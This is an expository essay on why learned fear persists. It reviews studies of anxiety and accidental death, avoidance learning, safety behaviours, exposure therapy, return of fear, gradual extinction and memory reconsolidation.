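If a low threshold protects people, those who are seldom afraid should have more accidents. William Lee, Michael Wadsworth and Matthew Hotopf tested this in 2006 with people born in Britain in 1946, whose teachers had rated how anxious they were at school. Jarrett (2006), in *Don’t worry, anxiety has its benefits*, reports that 0.72% of those who were not anxious at 13 died in accidents before they were 25, compared with 0.1% of the anxious ones. The calmer group's risk of accidental death at any given time was about six times as high (hazard ratio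 5.9).

That striking difference depends on very few deaths. The study included 4,070 people, and 0.1% of all of them would be only four. When Lee and colleagues used teachers' ratings from age 15 instead of 13, the ratio fell to 1.8. Ratings of the same pupils two years apart should measure much the same trait, so chance probably played a large part. After age 25 the advantage reversed, because anxious people died more often from illness.

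Lee later looked for the effect in much larger European cohorts and did not find it. The new analysis, in *Does anxiety keep you safe?*, covered 125,923 people and 12,648 deaths. Anxious people were no less likely to die from injuries up to age 30, and were more likely to die overall. Lee considers whether the first result was due to chance or whether anxiety was once more useful than it is now. Meacham and Bergstrom cite the original finding as evidence that anxiety is useful, but the larger analysis considerably weakens that evidence.

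Researchers who cite the British study often pair it with one from Norway. In *Levels of anxiety and depression as predictors of mortality*, Mykletun, Bjerkeset and colleagues (2009) followed 61,349 adults for an average of 4.4 years as part of the HUNT study, a health survey of one county. They counted deaths from all causes, not just accidents. People with the fewest anxiety symptoms and people with the most both had higher mortality than those in between.

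The size of the effect among the least anxious people depends a good deal on the statistical adjustments. Of the people with the lowest anxiety scores, 4.7% died, compared with 3.0% of those with moderate scores, so their odds of dying were about 1.6 times as high. Adjusting for age and sex cuts this ratio to 1.14. Also adjusting for illness, physical symptoms, smoking, exercise and other factors raises it to 1.27, or to 1.48 if people with likely depression are left out.

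That final rise may come from the adjustment itself. If anxious people notice and report more aches and palpitations than equally healthy calm people, the adjustment would treat them as sicker than they are. Their survival would then look better than expected, and anxiety would seem protective even if it had no effect. Mykletun and colleagues acknowledge that they may have adjusted for too much, but doubt that this explains the overall shape. They speculate that calm people take more risks and are slower to see a doctor. The people surveyed were nearly 50 on average, so disease probably caused most of the deaths, and delayed visits to the doctor seem the more likely of the two explanations.

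At the other extreme, severe anxiety does not protect people from accidents. *Increased mortality among people with anxiety disorders* (Meier, Mattheisen and colleagues, 2016) used Danish national registers covering about 3.3 million people. Those with a hospital diagnosis of an anxiety disorder were 2.6 times as likely to die in an accident as people without one. A comparison with healthy siblings gave similar results for unnatural deaths as a whole, so family background is unlikely to be the cause.

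However, many of these patients also had depression or misused alcohol or drugs, and the diagnosed group did not include people who never went to a hospital for their anxiety. The accidents also included deaths where nobody could establish the person's intention, and some of those may have been suicides. For people with a specific phobia, such as a fear of dogs, the increase in unnatural deaths was smaller and could have been due to chance.

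None of these studies measured a threshold. Their questionnaires and ratings mostly record how often someone feels or seems tense, and a person who often feels tense can still cross the road without looking.

### An experiment to separate the explanations

As predicted, thresholds changed with the costs of error when experimenters stated those costs, and fear spread further after worse harm, though stronger learning could also explain the second result. The prediction about accidents failed its largest test. Individual history has affected people's responses in nearly every experiment that varied it, but this doesn't rule out an effect of costs, since both can affect the same person.

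Most experiments lack a way to change the consequences of a miss without also changing how frightened people are. One solution is to test participants in pairs. Both would look at faces that range from calm to angry, a task that *Decision making from economic and signal detection perspectives* uses to explain signal detection. Half of the faces would be dangerous, and the first participant would get a shock after each of these unless she paid a small fee to press a button. The second participant would receive a shock whenever the first did, regardless of her own answers, and would earn the same amount for every correct answer. Both would receive the same number of shocks at the same strength, but only the first would have a reason to respond to weaker evidence.

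Some pairs would face mild shocks and others strong ones. The experimenters could ask participants how much money they would give up to avoid each kind of shock. Suppose they would give up 5 times the fee for pressing to avoid a mild shock and 20 times the fee to avoid a strong one, and that the curves for safe and dangerous faces are two standard deviations apart. The formula from the lion example then puts the first participant's best threshold at 0.31 for mild shocks and −0.47 for strong ones.

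| What moves the threshold | False alarms by the participant who can prevent shocks | False alarms by her partner |
|---|---|---|
| The cost of a miss | Rise from 38% to 68% with stronger shocks | Stay at 16% |
| Fear itself | Rise with stronger shocks | Rise with stronger shocks |
| How often danger came in the past | No change with stronger shocks | No change with stronger shocks |

The same experiment could test the effect of history. As in the experiment with stripes, half the pairs would first see a block in which dangerous faces were rare, and the other half a block in which they were common. The experimenters should also ask everyone how likely a shock is after each face. If stronger shocks made people press more without raising these estimates, their false alarms would be a response to the cost of error. If stronger shocks also raised the estimates above the real frequency of shocks,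 at least some of the false alarms would come from mistaken beliefs.

Such an experiment could help us understand anxiety disorders by showing whether a patient who presses too often overestimates the chance of a shock, dislikes shocks more than other people do, or presses more than that estimate or dislike would justify. It could not show why monkeys learn to fear snakes so easily, because it measures only how people respond to the costs of error in a laboratory.

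## Whether false fear lasts because evidence is avoided or misread

Years after the bite, the woman may still fear dogs because she has met few of them since, or she may have met plenty and learned little from them. An hour in a room with a calm dog would help to show which. If she only lacks evidence, her fear should fall about as fast as anyone else's. If she gives too little weight to what she sees, it should fall slowly. If she takes calm behaviour as a further sign of danger, as someone with a trapped prior would, it should stay the same or grow.

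Therapists have run versions of this test for decades, and most of the results favour the first explanation. But a person who meets dogs every day can still lack evidence. An early demonstration of this used dogs as subjects.

### The dogs that kept jumping

In the early 1950s, Richard Solomon and Lyman Wynne put dogs in a box with a barrier across the middle. A signal came on, and soon after, the floor on the dog's side gave a strong shock. The dogs soon learned to jump the barrier as soon as the signal came on. When the experimenters turned the shock off for good, the dogs kept jumping, some of them for hundreds of trials.

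Krypotos, Effting and colleagues (2015), in *Avoidance learning*, explain why such behaviour puzzled psychologists of the time. Behaviourists would not explain an action by an event that had not happened yet, so they could not accept the obvious explanation that the dog jumps to prevent a shock. Orval Mowrer's *two-factor theory* offered an alternative. The dog first learns to fear the signal. It then learns to jump because jumping gets it away from the signal, and the relief rewards the jump, while missing the shock is only a by-product.

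If relief drives the jumping, a dog that no longer fears the signal should stop jumping. Solomon's group tested this by putting dogs through extinction with a buzzer, and the dogs still jumped when they heard it. Rats also learn to avoid shocks that come at regular intervals without any signal, although the passage of time might serve as one.

In later theories, the dog instead expects a shock if it stays and none if it jumps. Every jump turns out as the dog expected. It hears the buzzer hundreds of times but never finds out what would happen if it stayed.

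The obvious remedy is to make the animal stay. In 1953 Solomon, Leon Kamin and Wynne used a glass barrier to stop some dogs from jumping on a few trials each day, and most of these dogs went on jumping whenever they could. This is weak evidence against enforced contact, because the dogs had only a few such trials at a time and could jump on all the others. In 1970 Morrie Baum reviewed experiments in which rats had to stay where they had once received shocks, and found that longer confinement worked better. Blocking avoidance can be unpleasant for the animal at first. *Intersect between brain mechanisms of conditioned threat, active avoidance, and reward* (Badarnee, Wen and colleagues, 2025) reports that rodents that have learned to avoid a shock largely stop freezing, but may abruptly start again if they lose the chance to avoid it.

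Vervliet and Indekeu (2015) found in *Low-Cost Avoidance Behaviors are Resistant to Fear Extinction in Humans* that people also keep taking precautions they no longer need. These people may not still be overestimating the danger, since under the smoke detector principle an easy precaution can be justified even when a shock is unlikely. But as Badarnee and colleagues point out, someone who can avoid a threat so easily has little reason to check whether it is still there.

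### How a precaution protects a fear

Suppose the woman will go near a dog only if its owner holds the lead tight. When the dog doesn't bite, she can attribute that to the lead. Psychologists call such a precaution a *safety behaviour*.

Lovibond, Mitchell and colleagues reproduced this in the laboratory in *Safety behaviours preserve threat beliefs* (2009). Volunteers learned that a cue predicted a shock and that pressing a button would prevent it. During extinction, one group could still press the button and the other could not. The experimenters then took the button away from everyone and showed the cue again. The group that had gone without the button had lost most of its fear, while the other group still expected shocks and still sweated. The researchers call this *protection from extinction*.

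The Rescorla-Wagner rule explains this because the prediction error depends on the cue and the precaution together. Suppose the woman's expectation of a bite from a loose dog is 0.66, the same value reached after three shocks in the earlier example, and the learning rate is 0.3. The table shows what she would expect from a loose dog after ten safe meetings with dogs on tight leads.

| How much of the danger she thinks a tight lead removes | Expected danger at the first meeting | Expected danger from a loose dog after ten meetings |
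|---|---|---|
| None | 0.66 | 0.02 |
| Half | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| All | 0 | 0.66 |

In the last row, she expects nothing bad and nothing bad happens, so there is no surprise to learn from. In the middle row, she is mildly surprised at first, but she credits the good outcome partly to the dog and partly to the lead. She ends up trusting the lead more than before, although it has done nothing to protect her.

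Experiments support the last row most clearly. *Do safety behaviors preserve threat expectancy?* compared precautions that ruled out the harm with ones that only reduced it. In both experiments, people whose precaution ruled out the harm did not learn that the cue had become safe.

Precautions may even create fear. *Safety behaviors toward innocuous stimuli can maintain or increase threat beliefs* (van Dis, Krypotos and colleagues, 2022) studied people who took precautions against harmless cues. The rule predicts that this could raise their fear. If a tight lead counts as −0.66 and the woman sees it on a dog she isn't afraid of, she expects an outcome better than "no bite", which is impossible. When the dog doesn't bite, the outcome is still worse than she expected, so the rule raises her fear of that dog to 0.20. However, the same reasoning implies that a safety signal should lose its power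 when it appears alone, and animal experiments have contradicted that. A more natural explanation is that people take their own caution as a sign of danger.

### Two identical bags

The precautions in these experiments hid the truth completely, but outside the laboratory people usually see some of the evidence and choose which part to look at. Vanlooy and colleagues studied this with their two identical bags of balls and measured how much evidence people had when they kept a false belief.

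In each bag, three-quarters of the balls were one colour and a quarter were another. Only four of the 16 fixed draws came from one of the bags. Participants then made 84 draws of their own. The experiment with gains had 300 participants and the one with losses had 301. The experimenters first told participants in the loss experiment that they had earned £5 in a letter-counting game, to make the losses feel real.

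Participants estimated the share of the common colour in each bag. Because the bags were identical, the true gap was zero.

| What a ball could do | How often the better outcome came | Gap after the fixed draws | Gap after 84 free draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earn points | 75% | 10 points | 4 points |
| Earn points | 25% | 13 points | 2 points |
| Lose points | 75% | 9 points | 7 points |
| Lose points | 25% | 14 points | 1 point |

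By the end, only the gap among people who seldom lost, 7 points, was clearly different from zero. It was also larger than the gap among people who often lost (*p* = 0.023). Someone who seldom loses has little reason to try the other bag.

Missing evidence can't be the whole explanation, though. People who seldom lost took their supposedly better bag 60% of the time, so on average they drew about 34 balls from the other one. That should have been enough to correct an impression based on four draws. Some of them may have drawn very few balls from the other bag, since 34 is only an average. But others probably saw the evidence and gave it too little weight.

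The experiments also don't establish that false beliefs last longer when people are avoiding losses than when they are seeking gains. Vanlooy and colleagues did not compare the two experiments directly. Among people who usually got the better outcome, the final gaps were 7 points for losses and 4 for gains. Judging by how much individual estimates varied, the difference between these gaps has a standard error of about 3 points, so it could easily be due to chance. The only harm was a small loss of money. Vanlooy and colleagues expect stronger effects from frightening outcomes, but this has not yet been shown with this task.

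### Avoidance that often fails

Avoidance with little drawback may last because people have no reason to give it up. Labrenz, Kalenbach and colleagues (2025), in *Costly pain avoidance and its impact on the modulation and extinction*, tested avoidance that had a clear drawback. They taught 33 healthy volunteers that a visual cue came before a painful inflation of a balloon in the rectum, which imitates the pain of some bowel disorders. In the next phase, volunteers could try to avoid the pain on most trials when they saw the cue. This worked about half the time. Otherwise, the pain came at a moment they could not predict.

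Volunteers chose avoidance on 55% of trials. They chose it again 80% of the time after it succeeded and 66% of the time after it failed. After choosing to take the pain, they switched to avoidance only 36% of the time. These figures partly reflect stable differences between people, because a volunteer who always avoided would raise both the 80% and the 66% figures. Still, some people kept choosing avoidance after it had failed repeatedly.

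In the final phase, volunteers could no longer use avoidance, and they received no pain. Their estimates of how often pain followed the cue fell from 91% before the avoidance phase to 28% at the end. That was no longer reliably higher than the 11% they gave for a safe cue, but they still feared the pain cue much more than the safe one. As in the experiment with orange circles, having to face the cue corrected most of the estimate, but much of the fear remained.

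Volunteers who avoided more often were more afraid at the end of the avoidance phase, even after accounting for how afraid they had been before it. But how often they avoided did not predict their fear after the final phase. The experiment also had no comparison group without the option to avoid, so it can't show that avoidance caused the fear that remained.

### A photograph of a friend

Even if precautions block learning, a frightened person may not need to face dogs alone. Hornstein, Fanselow and colleagues (2025) ran two studies with 32 people each, reported in *Images of social support reminders, but not learned safety signals*. Participants first learned that a coloured square meant no shock would come. They then learned to fear pictures of a clock and a stool, while a picture of a cup stayed safe. During extinction, one feared picture always appeared with the safe square, and the other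 appeared with a photograph of the person who gave the participant the most support in daily life.

The photograph and the square both calmed people, whose palms sweated no more than they did for the cup. When the clock and the stool appeared alone, people sweated again at the picture that had come with the square, but not at the one that had come with the photograph. The same happened the next day after three unannounced shocks, though in the second study the direct comparison between the two pictures fell just short of statistical significance (*p* = 0.063).

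In the second study, participants also rated how strongly they expected a shock, from 0 to 10. Their ratings were no higher with the safe square than with the cup, but about half a point higher with the photograph. Hornstein and colleagues conclude that the photograph does not calm people by making a shock seem less likely. They suggest that it may make a shock seem easier to cope with, so people could still be surprised when none came, but they did not test this.

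However, half a point leaves little room for surprise. When the pictures later appeared alone, participants expected shocks from both, so the photograph had reduced their sweating without convincing them that the shocks were over. The studies show that a reminder of a friend interferes less than a safety signal does. But no feared picture went through extinction by itself, so they don't show whether the reminder is better than no company at all. A friend's company probably won't stop the woman from learning about dogs, as long as she doesn't think the friend would prevent a bite.

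### What happens when people stay in the room

Alexander's claim that intense exposure used to leave patients more afraid refers to *flooding*, in which a patient starts with what she fears most and stays with it. Gradual treatment starts with milder versions and works up to what she fears most. In 1973 Michael Gelder and colleagues compared the two in 36 patients with phobias. Both worked better than a control treatment, and neither was clearly more effective than the other.

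Wolfgang Fiegenbaum reported a longer comparison in 1988, with 48 people who had agoraphobia, a fear of places that are hard to leave. One group started with their worst situations, which is called flooding, and the other worked up to them gradually. The two groups had improved about equally after eight months, but after five years 76% of the flooding group said they were free of symptoms, compared with 35% of the gradual group. The groups were small and the patients judged their own recovery, so flooding may not be better. But these results are hard to reconcile with the idea that intense contact usually backfires.

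One long treatment session is often enough for a phobia of a single thing. Lars-Göran Öst developed a treatment that lasts up to three hours, and in 1991 he and colleagues tested it on 34 people with a phobia of spiders. Of those who worked with a therapist, 71% improved by a clinically meaningful amount, compared with 6% of those who worked alone from a manual. Thomas Ollendick and colleagues (2009) studied 196 children and adolescents with phobias in the United States and Sweden. After a single session of exposure, 55% no longer had their phobia, compared with 23% after a session of education and support and 2% of those on a waiting list.

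Spreading treatment over several weeks seems to add little. Barry Wright and colleagues (2023) assigned 268 British children with phobias to either one session or a longer course of therapy. Six months later, the two groups could approach what they feared about equally well, although many children missed that test.

These treatments involve more than contact. In Öst's method, the therapist handles the spider first and asks the patient to predict what it will do, then helps her test the prediction. A patient left alone with the spider might look away or misread what it does. The 6% improvement rate among people working alone from a manual at home doesn't show whether contact by itself is enough, because they may have avoided the spiders.

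Exposure sometimes makes people feel worse for a while. Edna Foa and colleagues (2002) followed 76 women with post-traumatic stress disorder after an assault, who relived the memory in detail during treatment. Once they began doing so, about one in ten had reliably worse symptoms, and about one in five became more anxious. These women benefited from the full treatment as much as the others did, though someone who saw only their first sessions might have concluded that their fear would last.

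More serious failures have occurred too. Brown, Price and Dombrovski (2023) recall in *Anxiety as a disorder of uncertainty* that Mary Cover Jones, who first used learning theory to treat frightened children in the 1920s, found some of her methods useless or even harmful. Therapists arrived at current forms of exposure by dropping what didn't work, so Alexander may be right about some early sessions.

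Trials also leave out people who won't take part. In 2007 Azucena Garcia-Palacios and colleagues offered treatment to 150 people with phobias, and 27% refused to face what they feared in real life, compared with 3% who refused a virtual version. Fewer people drop out once they have started. Clarissa Ong and colleagues (2016) put the rate at about 15% in trials of exposure for obsessive-compulsive disorder. If a quarter of patients refuse treatment and seven in ten of the rest improve, it helps only about half of those offered it.

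### Should patients give up their precautions?

Many therapists ask patients to give up their safety behaviours, and one trial suggests that this matters a great deal. In 2004 Mark Powers and colleagues had people with a fear of enclosed spaces spend time in a small chamber. Among those with no precautions available, 94% reached a good level of functioning, compared with 44% of those told to use precautions, such as opening a small window, and 45% of those who knew they could use them but were encouraged not to. Knowing that precautions were available seems to have done as much harm as using them. The trial divided 72 people among five conditions, so each figure comes from a small group.

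Other results suggest the opposite. In 2011 Stanley Rachman and colleagues asked 80 students to repeatedly touch something they found contaminated. Half cleaned their hands with a wipe after each touch, yet their fear fell as much as the others' did. According to the table above, they should have stayed afraid if they had attributed their safety entirely to the wipe. In 2016 Ann Meulders and colleagues published a meta-analysis of 23 experiments and found no convincing case for either removing safety behaviours or adding them.

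Whether a precaution such as a wipe keeps someone from learning that her fear is false may depend on what she expects to happen. Someone who fears catching a disease hours later could credit the wipe for her good health, but someone who fears unbearable disgust finds out, before she uses the wipe, that she can bear it. Precautions might also persuade some people who refuse treatment to begin it. A sensible compromise is to allow a precaution that helps the person approach what she fears, and then to drop it so that she can see what happens without it.

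### Signs of misreading

Frightened people misread some evidence even when they don't avoid it. In 1989 Andrew Tomarken, Susan Mineka and Michael Cook showed women pictures of snakes or spiders, mushrooms and flowers. A shock, a tone or nothing followed each kind of picture equally often. Women who strongly feared the animals overestimated how often a shock had followed those pictures, but judged the other combinations fairly accurately. Avoidance can't explain this, because everyone saw every trial.

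Fear may affect perception as well as memory. Michael Vasey and colleagues (2012) asked 57 people who feared spiders to approach live tarantulas several times over eight weeks. Those who felt more afraid judged the spiders to be larger.

But these distortions don't seem to prevent recovery. In 1992 Peter de Jong and colleagues repeated the task with pictures and shocks, and found that people already treated for spider phobia did not overestimate how often shocks followed spider pictures. If treatment caused the difference, contact with spiders corrected both the fear and the misreading.

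Strong fear doesn't always slow learning either. Grill, Kloft and colleagues (2025), in *Threat expectancies in a VR fear conditioning paradigm follow non-linear extinction patterns*, put 70 people who were afraid of spiders into a virtual room where one colour of lamplight predicted a spider. When the spiders stopped coming, participants gradually stopped expecting them, and those with the most severe fear learned about as fast as the rest. This tests the misreading view only indirectly, because participants had to unlearn a belief about a lamp. Individuals varied considerably. Judging by the spread in the fitted model, about one person in ten showed no fall in expectation, though some of them may have had low expectations to begin with.

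That variation may matter in treatment. Grill and colleagues cite a clinical trial in which the size of the gap between what patients feared and what happened did not predict their outcomes, but how far they revised their expectations afterwards did. Two patients can therefore be equally surprised and learn different amounts, as the misreading view implies. The finding doesn't show why, since a patient might keep her old expectation by crediting a precaution or by deciding that the dog was unusual.

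In trials that Krypotos and colleagues cite, patients improved about as much whether they left exposure sessions while still very afraid or waited until their fear had faded. This is evidence against the best explanation of how a fear could become trapped, which was that the person counts her own panic as part of the harm. If she did, leaving while very afraid should be the worst way to end a session. The trials were small, but they suggest that panic during exposure doesn't usually undo its benefits.

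### Which explanation fits whom

Fears of a single thing, such as dogs or spiders, probably last mostly because people lack evidence of safety. Many people keep such a fear for decades, then lose much of it within hours once somebody helps them stay close to what they fear. If they were severely and generally unable to read evidence of safety, the fear would not fade so quickly.

The same explanation can account for fears of things people can't avoid only if it includes the precautions they take. Someone with panic disorder may feel her heart race every week and sit down each time to prevent a heart attack. She has had hundreds of chances to learn that no heart attack follows, but she thinks sitting down prevented it. Like Solomon's dogs, she has never seen what would happen if she did nothing.

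Misreading is likely to matter more where the evidence is ambiguous. It's clear whether a dog has bitten, but someone who smiles at a party may still be hiding contempt, so a person who expects contempt can go to a party every week and keep thinking they see it. A 2015 review by Amanda Loerinc and colleagues is loosely consistent with this. It found that about half of patients across the anxiety disorders responded to cognitive behavioural therapy, a smaller share than in the best trials with simple phobias. But trials define response in different ways, and a patient can fail to respond for many reasons.

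One reason false fear can survive treatment is that the treatment tests the wrong belief. Brown, Price and Dombrovski describe two people who clean compulsively, one because germs might harm her family and the other because she dreads losing control of her surroundings. Leaving a break room at work dirty would do little for the first person if her family never goes there. She could have plenty of contact with dirt, and interpret what happens correctly, without learning whether germs will harm her family.

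A trapped prior in the strict sense, where fear rises over many harmless encounters with the feared thing, seems to be rare among people who complete exposure therapy. It could be more common among those who refuse the therapy, and no trial can rule that out, but avoidance is the more obvious obstacle for them. According to Brown, Price and Dombrovski, patients who avoid more before treatment respond less well to it, even after accounting for symptom severity, and avoidance falls before other symptoms do during exposure therapy. Therapists therefore often spend the first sessions getting patients to approach what they fear.

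## Whether learned fear can be erased or only suppressed

A patient who has spent three hours with a calm dog may lose most of her fear of dogs, only for some of it to return a few months later. *From Extinction Learning to Anxiety Treatment* (Carpenter, Pinaire and Hofmann, 2019) gives the example of someone treated for a fear of public speaking who learns to speak calmly to a group at the clinic. Her fear may still return when she has to speak at work, when she speaks again after a long gap, or when an audience laughs at her.

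Psychologists use the term *return of fear* when an extinguished fear comes back. They call it *renewal* when the fear returns after a change of place, *spontaneous recovery* when it returns after time has passed, and *reinstatement* when it returns after a new encounter with the harm itself, without the cue.

Extinguished fear can return in rats through renewal, spontaneous recovery and reinstatement. Paskewitz and colleagues describe experiments in which rats learn to fear a cue in one box and go through extinction in a second box with a different smell, floor and walls. The rats fear the cue again when returned to the first box. They also fear it in a third box where nothing bad has happened to them, so renewal isn't only a fear of the place where they were shocked. Gregory Quirk tested rats at various times up to 14 days after extinction and found that they froze more the longer he waited.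 In reinstatement experiments, rats get a few shocks without the cue after extinction and then fear the cue again, especially if those shocks came in the box where they are tested.

The simplest form of the Rescorla-Wagner rule can't explain why a rat's extinguished fear returns after two weeks or in a new box. Under this rule, once extinction has reduced the rat's expectation of shock to zero, nothing records that it was ever higher, and only following the cue with a shock can raise it again. Since the fear returns without any new pairing, some of the original learning must survive extinction.

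### Two memories in competition

The psychologist Mark Bouton proposed that extinction leaves the first memory intact and adds a second. Like an ambiguous word, the tone then has two meanings, "shock" and "no shock", and the animal uses its surroundings to choose between them. The second meaning is more closely tied to the place where the animal learned it. In the extinction box, a rat remembers that the tone is safe, but anywhere else it tends to expect a shock.

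Bouton counts time as part of the surroundings, which makes spontaneous recovery a kind of renewal. A person's bodily state can count too. Carpenter and colleagues mention research in which fear returned when people's caffeine intake differed between extinction and the test.

This explains the pattern well, but not when a learner will store a second memory and when it will revise the first. If every new experience created a separate memory, nobody would ever correct a belief.

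### A room that becomes a safety signal

Paskewitz and colleagues argue that the Rescorla-Wagner rule can explain much of the return of fear without a second memory, as long as the room counts as a cue. The room can then become a signal of safety.

Suppose a tone has a strength of 0.66, as it did after three shocks in the earlier example, and extinction takes place in a new room that starts at 0. On each trial the tone and the room lose the same amount of strength, until the two sum to zero, with the tone at 0.33 and the room at −0.33.

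| Situation | Tone | Room | Expected danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of extinction | 0.66 | 0 | 0.66 |
| End of extinction | 0.33 | −0.33 | 0 |
| Tone in a different room (renewal) | 0.33 | 0 | 0.33 |
| Same room, after a third of its safety has faded (spontaneous recovery) | 0.33 | −0.22 | 0.11 |
| Same room, after one shock without the tone (reinstatement) | 0.33 | −0.03 | 0.30 |

In the last row, the learner expected no shock in the room, so the prediction error is 1. At a learning rate of 0.3, one shock removes nearly all of the room's protection.

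In this example the learner unlearns half of its fear, and the room suppresses the other half. *Molecular Mechanisms of Reconsolidation-Dependent Memory Updating* similarly observes that extinguished fear usually returns only in part. The review also describes brain changes during extinction that look like a weakening of the connections that support the fear. So extinction probably erases some of the fear, but not all of it.

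The table's explanation of spontaneous recovery depends on an extra assumption, that safety signals fade with time while danger signals don't. Paskewitz and colleagues cite an experiment in which rats learned one cue for danger and another for safety. After 35 days, the danger cue frightened them as much as it had after one day, but the safety cue calmed them less.

Research on people fits this less well. Anderson, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A systematic review of spontaneous recovery in human fear conditioning*, reviewed 242 articles and tentatively concluded that fear returns most strongly about a day after extinction and less strongly after weeks. If what people learned about safety faded steadily, fear should return more strongly after longer delays. But few of the experiments varied the delay, and those that did had mixed results.

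Another result is hard to explain if rats learn only that a room is safe. In an experiment that Paskewitz and colleagues discuss, rats went through extinction with one cue in one room and a second cue in another. Fear returned when the experimenters swapped the rooms, although both rooms should have signalled safety equally well. The rats had apparently learned that each cue was safe in a particular room, which is closer to Bouton's account. The rule can represent this if the learner also keeps a number for each combination of cue and room. With that addition, the rule predicts faster extinction after a change of room, but the evidence for that is mixed.

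### Inferring a new cause

Samuel Gershman and Yael Niv's theory of latent causes, the hidden situations mentioned earlier, offers an answer to the question Bouton's account leaves open. A rat in a conditioning experiment never sees the experimenter's plan, but it can infer that one plan produces tones with shocks and another produces tones alone. If a new experience resembles earlier ones, the rat attributes it to the old cause and revises what it expects from that cause. If the experience is very different, the rat infers a new cause and leaves the old expectation unchanged.

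Suppose a rat has learned that a tone brings a shock of strength 8. Before each change, it thinks there is a 90% chance that the old cause is still at work. Shocks from the old cause follow a bell curve centred on the strength that the rat expects, with a standard deviation of 2. A new cause could produce any strength from 0 to 10 with equal likelihood. The bell curve's peak is about twice as high as the flat line for the new cause, so a shock of exactly the expected strength makes the odds on the old cause 9 × 2, or 18 to 1. If the shock differs from the expected strength by *d*,

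odds on the old cause = 18 × e to the power −*d*²/8.

| What follows the tone | Strength expected | Strength felt | Chance that the old cause is still at work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shocks stop at once | 8 | 0 | 0.6% |
| Shocks drop at once to a very weak level | 8 | 1 | 4% |
| Gradual reduction, first step | 8 | 4 | 71% |
| Second step | 4 | 2 | 92% |
| Third step | 2 | 1 | 94% |
| Last step | 1 | 0 | 94% |

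The gradual rows assume that the rat hears enough tones at each level for its expectation to catch up before the next drop.

When the shocks stop abruptly, the rat is almost certain that a new cause is active. It soon learns to expect no shock from the new cause, but it still expects a shock of 8 whenever the old one is active. If it hears the tone a month later and can't tell which cause is active, it should expect a shock of 4 on average. After the gradual reduction, the rat expects almost no shock even from the old cause, so little fear remains to return.

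In the full theory, the learner can revise its expectations for both the old cause and the new one. Berwian, Hitchcock and colleagues (2025), in *Using computational models of learning to advance cognitive behavioral therapy*, explain that if it gives the old cause a probability of 0.8 and the new one 0.2, it revises its expectations for each in those proportions. They expect revising the old cause to reduce fear slowly and lastingly, and inferring a new one to reduce it quickly but leave a risk of relapse.

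### Taking the shocks away slowly

The theory makes the odd prediction that giving an animal a few more shocks during extinction, in the right order, should protect it against later fear. *Gradual extinction prevents the return of fear* (Gershman, Jones and colleagues, 2013) tested this with rats that had heard three tones, each ending in a shock. The next day every rat heard 24 more tones. One group got no more shocks, a second got five at growing intervals (after tones 1, 3, 6, 10 and 15), and a third got five at mostly shrinking intervals (after tones 1, 6, 10, 13 and 15). No group got shocks during the last nine tones.

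The researchers tested some rats after 30 days and gave others two shocks without the tone before testing them. The table shows how much of the time the rats froze during the tone at the end of extinction and at the test.

| Shocks during extinction | Tested after 30 days | Tested after two shocks without the tone |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24%, then 28% | 13%, then 54% |
| Increasingly rare | 30%, then 22% | 26%, then 32% |
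| Increasingly frequent | 27%, then 34% | 23%, then 56% |

The results in the second column are more impressive. Two shocks brought back a lot of fear in the other groups but very little in the rats whose shocks had become rarer. Some of the fear that returned was fear of the box, since the other groups also froze more before the tone began. After 30 days there was little recovery to prevent, because the rats given ordinary extinction froze only 4 percentage points more than before.

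Gershman, Jones and colleagues (2021), in *Corrigendum*, corrected an error in the analysis and removed one rat that had no data for the 30-day test. They also reported a difference they had missed, which was that freezing had risen on the day after extinction in both groups that got extra shocks, but not in the group that got none. The main result held, but testing the rats only on that day would have made ordinary extinction look better.

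This schedule is also an imperfect test of the theory because it made the shocks rarer rather than weaker, so each missing shock was as big a surprise as in ordinary extinction. Kennedy, Lee and colleagues (2024) came closer to the worked example in *Prediction error determines how memories are organized in the brain*. They trained rats with shocks of 0.8 milliamps, then cut the strength to 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1 on successive days before stopping them. They compared this gradual reduction with ordinary extinction in six experiments, mostly with eight rats to a group.

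Weakening the shocks step by step reduced the return of fear. Giving the same weak shocks in a scrambled order or going straight to the weakest shock did not, which is consistent with the table of causes. In each of three experiments that tested both spontaneous recovery and reinstatement, the gradual method clearly helped on only one of the two tests, and not always the same one. When Kennedy and colleagues pooled the comparable rats, 46 against 47, the gradual group froze less at the spontaneous recovery test by about 0.9 standard deviations, a large effect.

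Gradual extinction led to *more* return of fear than ordinary extinction when it took place in a different box from the original shocks, or began three weeks after them instead of the next day. The change of place or time may have made the rats infer a new cause. The model that Kennedy and colleagues used had predicted that neither change would matter, although other versions of the theory allow for it. These results matter for anyone hoping to use the method, because people who seek treatment for a fear usually do so long after it began, and in a clinic.

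Tests with people have been disappointing. In *The effect of gradual extinction training* (Wang, Luck and colleagues, 2024), 108 volunteers learned that a picture of a bird or a fish came before a shock, then went through one of the three schedules from the 2013 rat experiment. Fear didn't extinguish in either group that got extra shocks, so the experiment couldn't show whether a gradual schedule keeps an extinguished fear from returning. Volunteers' ratings suggested that some had spotted the pattern and were waiting for the next shock. A person who notices that shocks are becoming rarer learns when to expect them, rather than learning that they have stopped.

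Wang and colleagues also review earlier studies of gradual extinction. One team ran three experiments with 339 people in total and found no advantage for gradual extinction. Another used chocolate mousse instead of shocks. Gradual extinction slowed the return of people's expectation of mousse, but not of their desire for it.

### Rewriting a recalled memory

In 2000 Karim Nader, Glenn Schafe and Joseph LeDoux reported an experiment that suggested a more direct way to remove a fear. They played rats a tone the animals had learned to fear, then injected a drug that blocks the making of new proteins into the amygdala, a brain region central to fear. The rats later froze much less when they heard the tone. The drug had no such effect if the tone wasn't played before the injection. The researchers concluded that recalling a memory makes it briefly unstable, so the brain has to store it again.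 Storing it again is called *reconsolidation*, and anything that disrupts this process might weaken or rewrite the memory.

That drug was unsuitable for people. In 2009 Marie Monfils and colleagues tried to get the same result in rats by timing alone. They played the tone once as a reminder, waited, and carried out ordinary extinction while the memory was supposedly unstable, and the fear did not return.

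Daniela Schiller and colleagues reported the same in people a year later, in *Updating Fearful Memories with Extinction Training during Reconsolidation*. Volunteers learned to fear a picture and had extinction training the next day. One group got a reminder ten minutes before extinction, another six hours before, and a third got none. A day later, fear returned in every group except the ten-minute one. The method needed only one extra showing of the picture and a short wait, so therapists could have adopted it at once.

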